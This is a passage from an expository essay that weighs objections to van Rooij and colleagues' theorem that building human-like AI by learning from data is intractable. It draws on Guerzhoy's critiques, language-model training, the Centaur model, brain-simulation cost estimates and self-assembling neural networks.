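Guerzhoy also gives a version that this reply can't answer. The task is to learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is below or above 128. A program can do this by averaging the pixel values, and a learner can find that program as easily as the newcomer does in the first town. If the same reasoning implies that this task is intractable too, the reasoning is wrong. The error is the step from a theorem about all samplable distributions to a claim about one of them, so the theorem itself still holds.

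He compares this step to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-hard. Some formulas are easy, such as those in 2-SAT, where each condition involves at most two variables. "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. An algorithm can follow such implications from variable to variable. In the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or b) and (not-b or c)", if b were false, the first condition would make a true and the second would make a false, so b must be true. The third condition then makes c true, and a can be either true or false. The method is still fast with thousands of variables because it never has to search through all the combinations.

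Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown human behaviour to be either easy or hard to learn. He does not claim that it resembles 2-SAT.

His critique appears to have been published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the Ingenia theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) repeats the diagnosis and lists the critique as a 2026 article in that journal, but the entry gives no volume or page numbers and links to a preprint. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have replied there so far.

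### How much does "samplable" rule out?

Their paper does contain material for a defence, including the fact that the proof doesn't rely on absurd distributions. The standard theory of learning requires a learner to cope with every distribution, even those that no efficient process could produce. Van Rooij and colleagues require it to cope only with samplable ones. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij, like the paper, treats this restriction as significant.

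Restricting the data to samplable distributions is a real concession to the learner. Blanc and colleagues prove that some tasks need exponentially many examples under the standard definition but take only polynomial time under this restriction. Their construction uses an enormous set of strings that an efficient sampler mostly misses, except for a few members stored in it. The labels are arbitrary inside the set and always 0 outside it. If the examples can come from anywhere in the set, the learner has to see a large part of it, because one string's label gives no information about another's. But an efficient sampler will either repeat the same few members or produce strings outside the set, so the learner can do well by memorising the labels it sees and answering 0 otherwise.

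A task that stays hard for samplable distributions is more worrying than one that is hard only on data no feasible process could generate. Guerzhoy answers that the restriction still admits many distributions that have nothing to do with people. A samplable distribution can often produce gibberish that nobody would say, or outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

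Another result from Blanc and colleagues supports him. For some tasks, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the program that generates the data has size at most s. If the program can be larger by a factor of roughly n log s, the learner needs exponentially many. So we can infer little about how hard human behaviour is to learn from the fact that it is samplable. We would also need to know which samplable distributions it resembles.

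### Is the theorem a lower bound?

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a "reliable lower-bound" on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data because they gave Dr. Ingenia ideal conditions.

This is wrong because they made the task easier in some ways but also made it harder by requiring the method to work for every samplable distribution. Imagine someone who wants to know the shortest possible driving time from Utrecht to Amsterdam. He assumes an empty road and a perfect car, but calculates the time for a route through every town in the Netherlands. The trip can take less time than he calculates, even though he assumed ideal conditions.

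Guerzhoy says that the proof simplifies Dr. Ingenia's problem in some ways without showing that it doesn't make the problem harder in others, so the result is not a real bound. A stronger form of his objection is possible. If human behaviour is samplable, a method that worked for all samplable distributions would also work for human behaviour, so learning human behaviour is at most as hard as the general task. A lower bound would require it to be at least as hard, and the proof gives no reason to think it is.

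### The demand for a procedure

The authors have a stronger case when they ask anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable to prove that a tractable procedure for building it can exist and that they have one. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable.

But the authors go further and say that their theorem makes the challenge impossible to meet. That would follow only if human behaviour were as hard to learn as samplable distributions in general. Nobody has met the challenge so far, but without this assumption it hasn't been shown to be impossible.

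Children who learned from samples would only partly answer the proof. They would show that an efficient procedure for learning human behaviour exists, at least in a brain, but not what that procedure is. An engineer who promised to build a human-like mind would still have to explain how to do it.

Guerzhoy has since used the existence of people in a bolder argument, aimed at sceptics who think people are purely physical. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable if P does not equal NP. The Earth has produced such creatures by physical means, so either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P differs from NP than to accept the unlikely event. Some theorists share that doubt, though it is unusual.

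His own critique of the Ingenia theorem suggests a less drastic alternative. Intractability is a property of a whole family of cases, but the Earth produced human language only once. A process can succeed in one case without extraordinary luck, even if it isn't a fast method for all of them.

### Can the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy thinks it is conceptually possible to look for a proof about real human behaviour, but he sees several barriers. The most basic is that nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to one that lacks a mathematical definition, and van Rooij and colleagues define human behaviour only informally. They could avoid this by proving that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, in some suitable sense. Guerzhoy says this would be a very interesting result, but their paper does not contain it. Even a perfect description of how one population behaves would not be enough, because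 a method could have that population's behaviour built in, so the definition would have to cover an unlimited family of populations.

Inductive bias is another barrier to proving that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no bias helps across all possible problems, but a suitable one can help a great deal with a particular problem. Convolutional networks, for example, do well with photographs partly because their designers built in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. An equally good bias may exist for learning human behaviour, even if nobody ever finds it, and nobody has proved otherwise. The existing proof covers learners with every kind of bias, so this possibility leaves no gap in it, but a proof about human behaviour alone would have to rule it out.

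A defender could also look for some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. People could therefore follow the custom of the second town, and some spies and bank clerks once did similar work by hand.

Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. People have too little working memory to run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, so they write down intermediate steps. Including those steps in the data may make the task much easier, and leaving them out may make it a task that nobody cares about. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, but we learn nothing interesting about human minds from that. People may also mostly carry out algorithms that somebody has already published as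 computer code, in which case a learner whose data included the code would probably have a tractable task.

Human behaviour also does not become hard to learn just because people work on NP-hard problems, such as complicated timetables. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that any program that quickly generates instances of an NP-hard problem with the right answers draws those instances from an easier sub-problem, provided that NP differs from coNP (the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check). The program's random choices serve as a quick check of each answer, yes or no, and NP-hard problems do not have such checks for both answers. The same applies to people if they produce their correct solutions efficiently. This removes one possible source of hardness but not all of them, since the answers in the second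 town are easy to compute with the key but impossible to learn without it.

The low pass mark also makes this kind of repair harder. Suppose that 1% of what people do is encryption and that no learner can predict any of it. A program that guesses blindly there and does slightly better than guessing on the other 99% still meets the standard in AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard low to make their result stronger, but this means they would have to show that practically all human behaviour is unlearnable, not just a small part of it.

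The family of communities could instead include every community that people could form, even towns where people use secret ciphers for everything in daily life. That family contains hard cases, but a child who had only samples would fail in those towns too, so a machine that failed there would be no less human-like than she is. If the family contains only places where children succeed, the proof no longer applies to it.

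## If children escape the proof, do machines escape it too?

Children develop human cognition without contradicting the Ingenia theorem, because they only have to cope with the kinds of places where children grow up. But no machine has to cope with every samplable distribution either. Critics can argue that if this exempts children from the proof, it also exempts machines, and the theorem then has no bearing on what engineers can build.

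The charge is a dilemma about what AI-by-Learning covers:

- **Wide reading.** It covers any process that leads from experience to human competence. Children go through such a process all the time, so it can't be intractable.
- **Narrow reading.** It covers only methods that must approximate whatever samplable distribution they meet, and no bias helps with all of those. Children escape because they face no such demand. But every other physically possible learner escapes too, since each one starts in a particular state and learns in a particular environment.

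The full dilemma is a reconstruction, but critics have argued for versions of both halves. Guerzhoy presents the narrow half when he distinguishes the two meanings of D. His later argument that the Earth produced speaking creatures by physical means is the closest published argument to the wide half.

Blunter versions are common online. In the Hacker News thread *AGI is far from inevitable*, started by mpweiher, one commenter calls humans an existence proof that language can be learned from far less data than language models use. Another points out that the human genome has only about three billion base pairs. At two bits per pair, that is about 750 megabytes for the whole body. According to Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), the latest AI models have about a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, those take up two terabytes, more than 2,000 times as much. The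 second commenter infers that brains learn well through scale alone, but this doesn't follow, because a short description can contain a very good bias. A genome also does nothing without a cell and a womb. Still, the comparison suggests that the genetic part of a child's head start is small enough to fit in a program, even if nobody knows how to write it.

A learner escapes the proof only in the sense that the theorem doesn't imply that it will fail in the world it lives in. The theorem still rules out an efficient learner that succeeds everywhere, which matters a good deal to people who design ciphers but less to someone who wants to know whether a machine can learn to hold a conversation.

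On a reading between these two, AI-by-Learning might cover only methods that approximate human behaviour from samples of it alone. The theorem could then apply to machines but not to children, which is the defenders' best answer.

### Do language models do what Dr. Ingenia does?

Engineers first pre-train a language model on text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", most writers continue with "tea". If the network gave "tea" a probability of 0.8, its loss is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22; if it gave only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

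As Fortnow explains, this average is the sum of the text's entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model, and the divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can reduce the loss only by bringing the network's probabilities closer to the true ones.

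Training a language model to predict the next token is very like Dr. Ingenia's task. The passage so far corresponds to a situation, the next token to a behaviour, and the number of parameters limits the model's size much as K does. A child has no such target and no such stream of samples. Defenders of the theorem can therefore argue that it concerns fitting a record of human behaviour, which is a different task from growing up. Van Rooij and colleagues don't make this argument.

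The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the hardness proof applies to language models. Engineers only need a method that works on human text, and nobody has proved that finding one is intractable.

Pre-training is also an awkward example for the defenders, because machines easily meet the theorem's threshold for success on it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing is right 0.002% of the time. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022 that people guess the next token correctly about 30% of the time and that even small language models do better.

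Part of the explanation may be a suitable bias in the network's design. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on altered versions that no community would speak. One altered version put a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more readily. Imry Ziv and colleagues extended the test to more languages in 2025 and found that in most cases the models learned the altered version about as easily. It is therefore doubtful that these networks share a child's preferences, but they don't have to, because a bias only has to suit the text that people write.

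### Training without a human to copy

Engineers now train models further after pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this next stage in a 2025 report on its R1 models. To make one of them, R1-Zero, the researchers gave a pre-trained model problems in mathematics and programming. A program checked each final answer and rewarded the model if it was right. At this stage the model had no human solutions to imitate. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

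Self-play goes further. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model invent programming puzzles for itself to solve, while another program ran the code to check the answers. However, that model had already been pre-trained.

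A checker that fits in a short program, like the rules of Go, doesn't take these systems outside AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia receives only samples, but she may build any program she likes into her method, so a checker of this kind is a form of bias. Laboratory results and replies from users are different because they bring in information she doesn't have. A machine that learns from them has a richer input than the proof allows, so a defender who excuses children because adults answer their questions has to excuse the machine too.

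Self-play also trains a machine to win rather than to imitate people. AlphaGo Zero played much better than a network trained on human experts' games, but it predicted the experts' moves less well. In AI-by-Learning, a winning move that no person would make counts as an error. The theorem is about behaving like people, but van Rooij and colleagues draw conclusions about "human-like or -level" systems. A machine could reach human level at Go or mathematics without approximating human behaviour, and the theorem gives no reason to think this is hard.

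Defenders can answer that reinforcement learning adds little. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that when models get hundreds of attempts at each problem, those with only pre-training solve at least as many problems as those also trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to pick reliably among solutions it could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia disagreed, reporting that longer training let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. If Yue and colleagues are right, language models owe most of their abilities to samples of human behaviour. The defenders' description of the models would then be accurate, but it still wouldn't make the models' task intractable.

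The form of the samples matters too. Fortnow notes that current models can write down intermediate steps and continue from them, and can write and run code. A learner can get much more from text that shows people's working than from text that gives only answers. In the imaginary town with the secret key, a newcomer can learn nothing useful from the answers alone. But if the cipher is AES with a 128-bit key, its first step flips each bit of the 128-bit picture wherever the key has a 1. If she sees one picture and the first line of somebody's working, she can compare the two and read off the entire key.

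### The decoy argument

Van Rooij and colleagues call existing AI systems "decoys" because engineers built them in a feasible time, and no feasible procedure solves AI-by-Learning. They infer that these systems make large errors and fall below even the theorem's low standard.

A procedure that fails at the general problem may still perform well in human situations, because the distribution on which it fails need not be human behaviour. If that failure were enough to make a machine a decoy, every adult would be one too, because a child's development also finishes in a feasible time and so doesn't solve AI-by-Learning. The argument doesn't depend on what anyone was trying to do, so a defender can't exempt children by saying that they were never trying to solve the problem. The inference from failure at the general problem to poor performance in human situations is no better for machines than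 for people.

The paper also says that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but these could still be a tiny fraction of all situations. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are 2^1000 possible situations. A program that was wrong in 2^900 of them would be wrong in exponentially many, yet if all situations were equally common, it would make about one error in 10^30.

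They also don't show that errors "cannot be contained to be small". Fortnow's main theorem suggests how a trained model might contain them. He considers a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. He proves that if an efficient model fits these strings at least as well as coin-flipping does, and never gives any string an extremely small probability, then the model must be almost identical to coin-flipping. With a 128-bit key and strings of 1,000 bits, someone with unlimited computing time could describe each string in 128 bits, but the trained model can't get noticeably below 1,000.

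A model trained on a mixture of ordinary and encrypted behaviour could do the same, giving even odds on the encrypted part and still learning the rest. Fortnow thinks much of the power of machine learning comes from this ability to fall back on probabilities when it can't find exact answers.

The decoy claim has some support that doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems looked human-like until researchers tested them harder. One, by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues in 2023, found that language models often misjudged less common grammatical constructions. Such results are informative about the models tested, but the 2023 study provides little evidence about the models of 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues also advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like to conclude that the tests were too easy. Unless someone specifies in advance what would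 count as a hard enough test, no AI's success could count against the decoy claim.

Psychologists have another reason for caution, which doesn't depend on any theorem about intractability. Van Rooij and Guest compare an analogue clock with a digital one. Both tell the time, and one could find correlations between their parts, but they work in very different ways. A machine that behaved exactly like a person might likewise work differently inside, which would make it a decoy for a scientist who wants to explain the mind.

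### Does the theorem only defeat claims of inevitability?

Defenders can give up the claim that the theorem predicts what machines will fail to do, and argue more modestly that it only defeats the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. People who say it is inevitable then have to support that claim.

Some arguments for inevitability do fail in this way. In the Hacker News thread that mpweiher started, one commenter cites the universal approximation theorem, roughly the result that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and asks why progress should ever slow down, given enough resources. Another replies that the theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, not that any training method will find it. Polynomials can also approximate continuous functions, yet fitting ones of higher and higher degree to data often makes the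 results worse. Similarly, under the Ingenia theorem, efficient programs can exist and still be hard to find.

But the 2024 paper claims more than this. Its abstract announces a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, without restricting how they are created. Its introduction concentrates on inevitability, but also calls it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. The proof contains no dates and no probabilities of this sort. A reader who accepts the modest answer has to treat these statements as overclaims.

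Van Rooij and Guest word their 2026 restatement more carefully in some respects. They say that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, which leaves aside other ways of making a mind. They also deny only that AI systems can approximate people reliably and across all domains, whereas the 2024 paper makes the stronger claim that existing systems don't capture human behaviour even approximately. Yet they also predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. Defenders can therefore give the modest answer on van Rooij and Guest's behalf, but the two have not adopted it themselves.

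Both sides bear a burden of proof. Someone who says that human-level AI is certain to arrive should have a proof, or something close to one, while someone who says that it is likely needs only evidence, such as the rate at which systems have been improving. Someone who says that it is infeasible also needs a proof, which the theorem was meant to provide. Guerzhoy expects any demonstration of a machine with human-level language to come before a formal proof that such a machine is possible. If he is right, the lack of such a proof today is weak evidence about what engineers will achieve.

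### Centaur

A model called Centaur is close to a real attempt at Dr. Ingenia's project. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and wrote out each session in ordinary English. A typical transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and which key she pressed. The experiments include gambling, memory and category-learning tasks.

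The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They added new parameters, equal to about 0.15% of the original number, and trained these to predict the participants' choices. They held back one participant in ten from each experiment for testing.

The researchers scored Centaur with the same kind of loss used in pre-training. Its average loss on the held-out participants was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. A loss of 0.44 means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, and a loss of 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur also predicted people better than the other models did when the researchers changed a task's cover story, added a third option to a two-option task, or tested it on logical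 reasoning, which the training data did not include.

Whether this meets the theorem's standard depends on what counts as human-like. AI-by-Learning accepts any behaviour that people might display in a situation, so if some participants choose one slot machine and some choose the other, pressing either key counts as human-like. A program can then succeed every time just by pressing the left-hand key.

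A stricter method counts only the choice the particular participant made. Random guessing is then right half the time with two options, and less often with more. A program that chose at random according to Centaur's probabilities would match the participant at least 64% of the time on average. (This is a minimum because averaging the logarithms of probabilities and converting back never gives a figure above their ordinary average.) The proof requires a far smaller advantage over guessing. So for these 160 experiments, the 2024 paper's claim that existing systems fall below its low standard is wrong.

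Defenders can object that the experiments cover only a tiny part of human life. Federico Adolfi, who co-authored the Ingenia theorem, told *Science* in 2025 that they were like a grain of sand compared with the whole of cognition, and that he expected severe tests to break Centaur easily.

Other researchers soon ran such tests:

- Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. It repeated as many as 256. They could also get it to report a reaction time of one millisecond, which no human could manage.
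- Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur's predictions got worse, but in several cases they were still better than those of the psychologists' models. This suggests that Centaur relied partly on patterns in the answers and not on understanding what the participants had to do.
- Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play the part of a participant from beginning to end. In the original tests, it saw a person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one, and someone who has pressed the same key nine times will probably press it again. When Centaur had to generate the whole sequence itself, its behaviour differed systematically from that of real people.

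These are good reasons to doubt that Centaur simulates a human mind, as its makers hoped it would. But they don't show that it falls below the theorem's standard, which is low enough that a system could meet it even if anyone could tell it from a person after a few minutes of testing.

### What a finite result can and cannot count against

Neither Centaur's success nor any other experiment could refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns situations that get longer without limit. A method that handled every situation of up to a million bits might still need exponential time for longer ones.

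For the same reason, experiments can't confirm the theorem. It implies nothing about any system of fixed size, so it doesn't predict the failures of AI systems under rigorous testing, although van Rooij and colleagues write that these are just what it would lead one to expect. To get a prediction from it, one has to assume that human behaviour is among the hard cases and say roughly how long a situation must be before the computation required becomes prohibitive.

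The paper does make an assumption of this kind. It allows that learning may be practical for trivially simple situations, but says that it will take astronomical resources at the complexity of everyday life. Experiments can provide evidence against this claim. According to Fortnow, the latest models accept about a million tokens at once, each three or four bytes long, so a situation can be around 28 million bits long. If the number of steps needed for learning doubled with every bit, engineers would have run out of computing power at about 100 bits. Even if it grew only as 2^√n, where n is the number of bits, a 28-million-bit situation would take about 2^5300 steps.

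AI systems can evidently do better than chance on long passages of human text without that much computation, which is evidence against the claim that they can't meet the theorem's low standard. But a model can do this while ignoring nearly all of the passage, because the last ten words are often enough to predict a next word such as "tea". Its success therefore doesn't show that it understands a million tokens as a careful reader would.

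More recent results involve harder tasks. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses advances in proofs that AI systems have created or helped to create. It argues that AI and other advances have brought most of the practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. This is one blog's judgement rather than a measurement. AI-by-Learning scores human-like behaviour, so it does not cover new proofs, which show ability at or above a human level.

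Secure codes are the clearest case of an efficient rule that nobody can learn from examples, and they remain unbroken. By contrast, machines have done well on problems that look hard in general but have structure they can exploit. Anyone predicting that machines will fail to learn some part of human behaviour would need to show that its regularities are about as hard to find from examples as those of a secure code.

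## Could an engineer grow a mind, or simulate its growth?

Engineers don't have to start from records of human behaviour. If growing up is a feasible way to acquire a mind, they could try to run the same process on a computer. The argument that this would work goes as follows:

1. Human cognition is a form of computation.
2. A computer can simulate the growth of a brain and body with polynomial overhead, so the computing time grows only as some fixed power of the size and duration of the process.
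3. A newborn who grows up among people acquires human cognition.
4. A program that started from a newborn's state and ran her growth, with suitable company, would therefore acquire human cognition in polynomial time.

In the earlier notation, the program would store the newborn's state x_0, which evolution produced, and repeatedly apply the rule U to it.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept premise 1, that cognition is computation, so they must reject John Searle's argument that a simulated mind would no more think than a simulated storm would make anyone wet.

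Premise 2 applies a common working assumption in computer science, that ordinary computers can simulate any physical process with polynomial overhead. The likely exceptions are processes that depend on large-scale quantum effects, and few neuroscientists believe that human thought relies on those. Small errors in the simulation would also add up over twenty years, but the simulation doesn't have to match any real child. If the errors only made the simulated girl turn out differently, as one identical twin differs from another, she would still have a human mind.

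Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that such a program exists and runs in polynomial time. It doesn't show that anyone could find the program or would have enough computing power to run it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like program exists, so the disagreement is about those two questions.

### The cost of simulated growth

The computing power required depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Suppose only the connections between nerve cells, called synapses, matter. If a brain has 10^14 synapses, and the computer updates each one a thousand times a second with ten operations per update, it needs 10^18 operations for each second of the child's life. One of today's fastest supercomputers can do roughly that, so it could simulate the child in real time and produce an adult in twenty years. At about 30 megawatts, it would use 1.5 million times as much power as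 a brain.

Growth probably requires more detail than this, because chemical signals guide nerve fibres to their destinations and genes switch on and off along the way. In a 2008 report on simulating brains, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a simulation that included the cells' metabolism would need about 10^25 operations a second, the capacity of ten million such supercomputers. Simulating every atom would be hopeless. A brain contains around 10^26 atoms, and molecular simulations typically advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step. Simulating twenty years would require some 10^50 operations, which would take the supercomputer about 3 × 10^24 years.

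All of these simulations require a polynomial amount of computation, so even the atomic one counts as tractable. Whether simulating a single brain of fixed size is practical depends on the level of detail needed, which is a question for biologists.

The simulated child would also need company. If real people brought her up, a faster computer would not shorten her childhood, because they would talk to her at their usual speed. Recordings might not be enough, since the American infants in Kuhl's experiment learned nothing from recorded Mandarin. A language model could talk to her at any speed, but nobody knows whether a child could grow up normally with no other company.

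### Hiesinger's claim that growth has no shortcut

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist who studies how fruit flies' brains wire themselves, argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that engineers cannot skip the brain's growth by working out the finished brain from the genome and building it directly. The genome supplies rules for cells to follow rather than a picture of the finished brain. The brain's structure appears only as cells follow those rules, which takes time and energy.

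The numbers support his first point. Identifying one nerve cell among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so listing where 10^14 connections lead would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

Hiesinger uses cellular automata to explain why nobody can skip the growth. These are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some automata have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. If the row starts with a single cell on, then after 1,024 steps only two cells are on, each 1,024 places from the starting cell. We can work this out without running the automaton, because its pattern matches the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle.

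Rule 110 is barely more complicated. A cell will be off at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on now, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are off now. Otherwise it will be on. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Nobody knows a general way to predict it that is much faster than running it. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in polynomial time. Theorists therefore doubt that even a vast number of processors working in parallel could predict it dramatically faster.

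If growth resembles Rule 110, engineers have to run every step of it, but this doesn't make it intractable. A computer that updates a billion cells a second can run Rule 110 from a single cell for a million steps in well under an hour. The lack of a shortcut would hinder engineers most during design, because they could learn the effect of changing one rule of growth only by growing another brain. If each attempt took twenty years, they would learn very slowly.

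Hiesinger's comparison is an analogy, and nobody has proved that brains grow more like Rule 110 than like Rule 90. Engineers also don't need to reproduce every detail of a brain, since identical twins have differently wired brains and both learn to talk. Linsker's model left out nearly all the chemistry of real cells and still produced cells that respond to edges. There may be shortcuts to the features of a brain that matter for thinking, even if there are none to its exact wiring.

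### Did the Earth do something intractable?

Guerzhoy's argument, mentioned earlier, also suggests that a feasible physical route to a mind exists. He argues that if producing creatures that talk is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He concludes that sceptics who think people are purely physical may be begging the question by assuming P ≠ NP.

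The argument depends on the same assumption as premise 2, that computers can simulate physical processes efficiently. If they can't, the Earth might have done something that no computer could do in a feasible time, and we could infer nothing from it about P and NP.

Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P differs from NP than believe in such luck, but 88% of respondents to the 2019 poll he cites, by William Gasarch, thought that the two differ. The other option is that we were lucky, which he notes is less absurd if we consider that talking creatures, however rare, can only find themselves on a planet where they emerged. But if the chance per planet were 2^-1000, or about 10^-301, there would almost certainly be no talking creatures on any of even 10^24 planets. For luck to be a plausible explanation, the universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see.

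Luck also can't explain how children develop, because about 400,000 babies are born every day (Stefik and Price, 2024, *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*) and most of them are talking within a few years. Any extraordinary luck must have come earlier, in the process that made newborns what they are, and engineers who copied a newborn's state would not need that luck again.

A defender of the Ingenia theorem can reply that human language did not arise as a solution to the problem the theorem proves hard. That problem starts with samples from a target distribution, a size limit K and a pass mark. Nature had no target set in advance, and people described the result as human language only afterwards. Similarly, shuffling a pack of cards always produces some order, even though any particular order has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10^67.

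This reply successfully defends the theorem. Guerzhoy's own critique also implies that the theorem doesn't establish whether human minds are hard to produce, so one can reject the "if" in his argument and accept neither of his options. But the reply doesn't defend the claim in the 2024 paper's abstract that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable. If nature produced minds without solving AI-by-Learning, engineers who copy nature don't have to solve it either.

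### Finding the program

Engineers could look for rules of growth by trying many candidates and comparing the grown systems' behaviour with samples of human behaviour. They would be in Dr. Ingenia's position, because the methods she is allowed include growing a system. Or they could work out the newborn's state and the rules of growth by studying genomes, embryos and brains. The theorem doesn't cover this second approach, because its learner has only samples of behaviour and a size limit.

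Van Rooij and Guest make a broader claim, that no tractable account of abilities such as reasoning will come from machine learning "or otherwise". They cite *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), in which Patricia Rich and colleagues, including van Rooij, proved that inferring what goes on inside a system from how it behaves is intractable or even uncomputable, depending on the kind of explanation one wants. But this result also starts from behaviour and concerns systems in general, so it doesn't rule out biologists working out how one species grows by looking inside it.

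Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij give another reason for pessimism in *Modern Alchemy*, which compares attempts to reconstruct the mind with two historical cases of people copying something they had not invented. European potters tried for centuries to make Chinese porcelain before an alchemist in Saxony first made the true, hard kind in 1708. The Soviet Union and its allies needed only about five years to build working copies of IBM's System/360 computers. In both cases the copiers narrowed their search by spying, and the Soviet engineers also knew the general principles of how computers work. Guest and colleagues point out that people trying to reconstruct the mind have no instructions they could steal.

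Anyone can download a human genome, which is a recipe of sorts, but growing a person from it also takes a cell and a womb. If Hiesinger is right, nobody can tell what a genome will produce just by reading it.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, shows how far biologists are from such a program. By 1986 they had traced every cell division from the egg to the adult and mapped almost all the connections between the nerve cells. Forty years later, even with this knowledge, no one has written a program that grows a working worm from its genome.

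Scanning a newborn's brain would avoid the need to simulate the womb. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, but a newborn's brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't include the rules by which the connections change, and the simulation would need those rules from the start.

### Turing's child machine

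Alan Turing proposed a simpler version of this plan in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He guessed that a machine would need about a billion bits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. Sixty programmers working at his rate of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to fill that storage, if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make it easy to program.

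Turing expected to try several child machines and keep the best. He compared a machine's design to heredity, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He built one child machine and taught it a few things, but thought his teaching methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

Seventy years of research on infants has shown that newborns start with a great deal of structure, so a child machine may be much harder to write than Turing hoped when he compared a child's brain to a notebook with lots of blank sheets. This makes growing the structure an attractive alternative to writing it.

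### Networks that grow

Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, grow small neural networks, in most cases from a single node. Every node runs a copy of the same program, much as cells share the same DNA, and stores a list of numbers that describes its state. Growth proceeds in rounds:

1. Nodes exchange information with their neighbours and update their states.
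2. The program decides from each node's state whether to add a new node next to it.
3. The program sets the strength of each connection from the states of the nodes at its two ends.

After several rounds, the researchers test the grown network on a task and use its score to improve the program. They did this in two ways. One was an evolutionary method that compared 512 candidate programs at a time. The other, which began with input and output nodes already in place, adjusted the program by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. These are some of their results:

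| Task | Numbers in the program | Grown network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 | 14 | 4 nodes, 7 connections | Solved |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 162 | 10 nodes, 33 connections | 500 points, which counts as solved |
| Land a simulated spacecraft | 868 | 16 nodes, 78 connections | 116 points on average; 200 counts as solved |
| Recognise digits in 8-by-8 images (gradient descent) | 13,739 | 98 nodes | 93% correct |
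| Make a simulated animal run (gradient descent) | 11,889 | 56 nodes | 29 points, against 43.1 for a standard method |

This shows that a program can grow a working network using only local communication. But the tasks are easy, and a linear classifier with 650 adjustable numbers usually does about as well on digit images of this size. Growing the network for too long could also lower its score. With gradient descent, the average score for landing the spacecraft was 130 with 37 nodes and 110 with 77.

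The programs were also larger than the networks they grew. The spacecraft program contains 868 numbers and produces 78 connections, whereas a genome is far smaller than a list of the brain's connections. Najarro and colleagues expect that longer growth would produce networks larger than their programs, but they haven't shown it. They also acknowledge that their program grows the same network whatever the network experiences. It therefore models the part of development that needs no experience, and leaves out processes such as a child learning the language spoken around them.

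Later work addresses some of these limits. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control* (2024) examines the role of diversity among the nodes, which is hard to maintain when they all run the same program. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) studies spontaneous activity and learning from experience.

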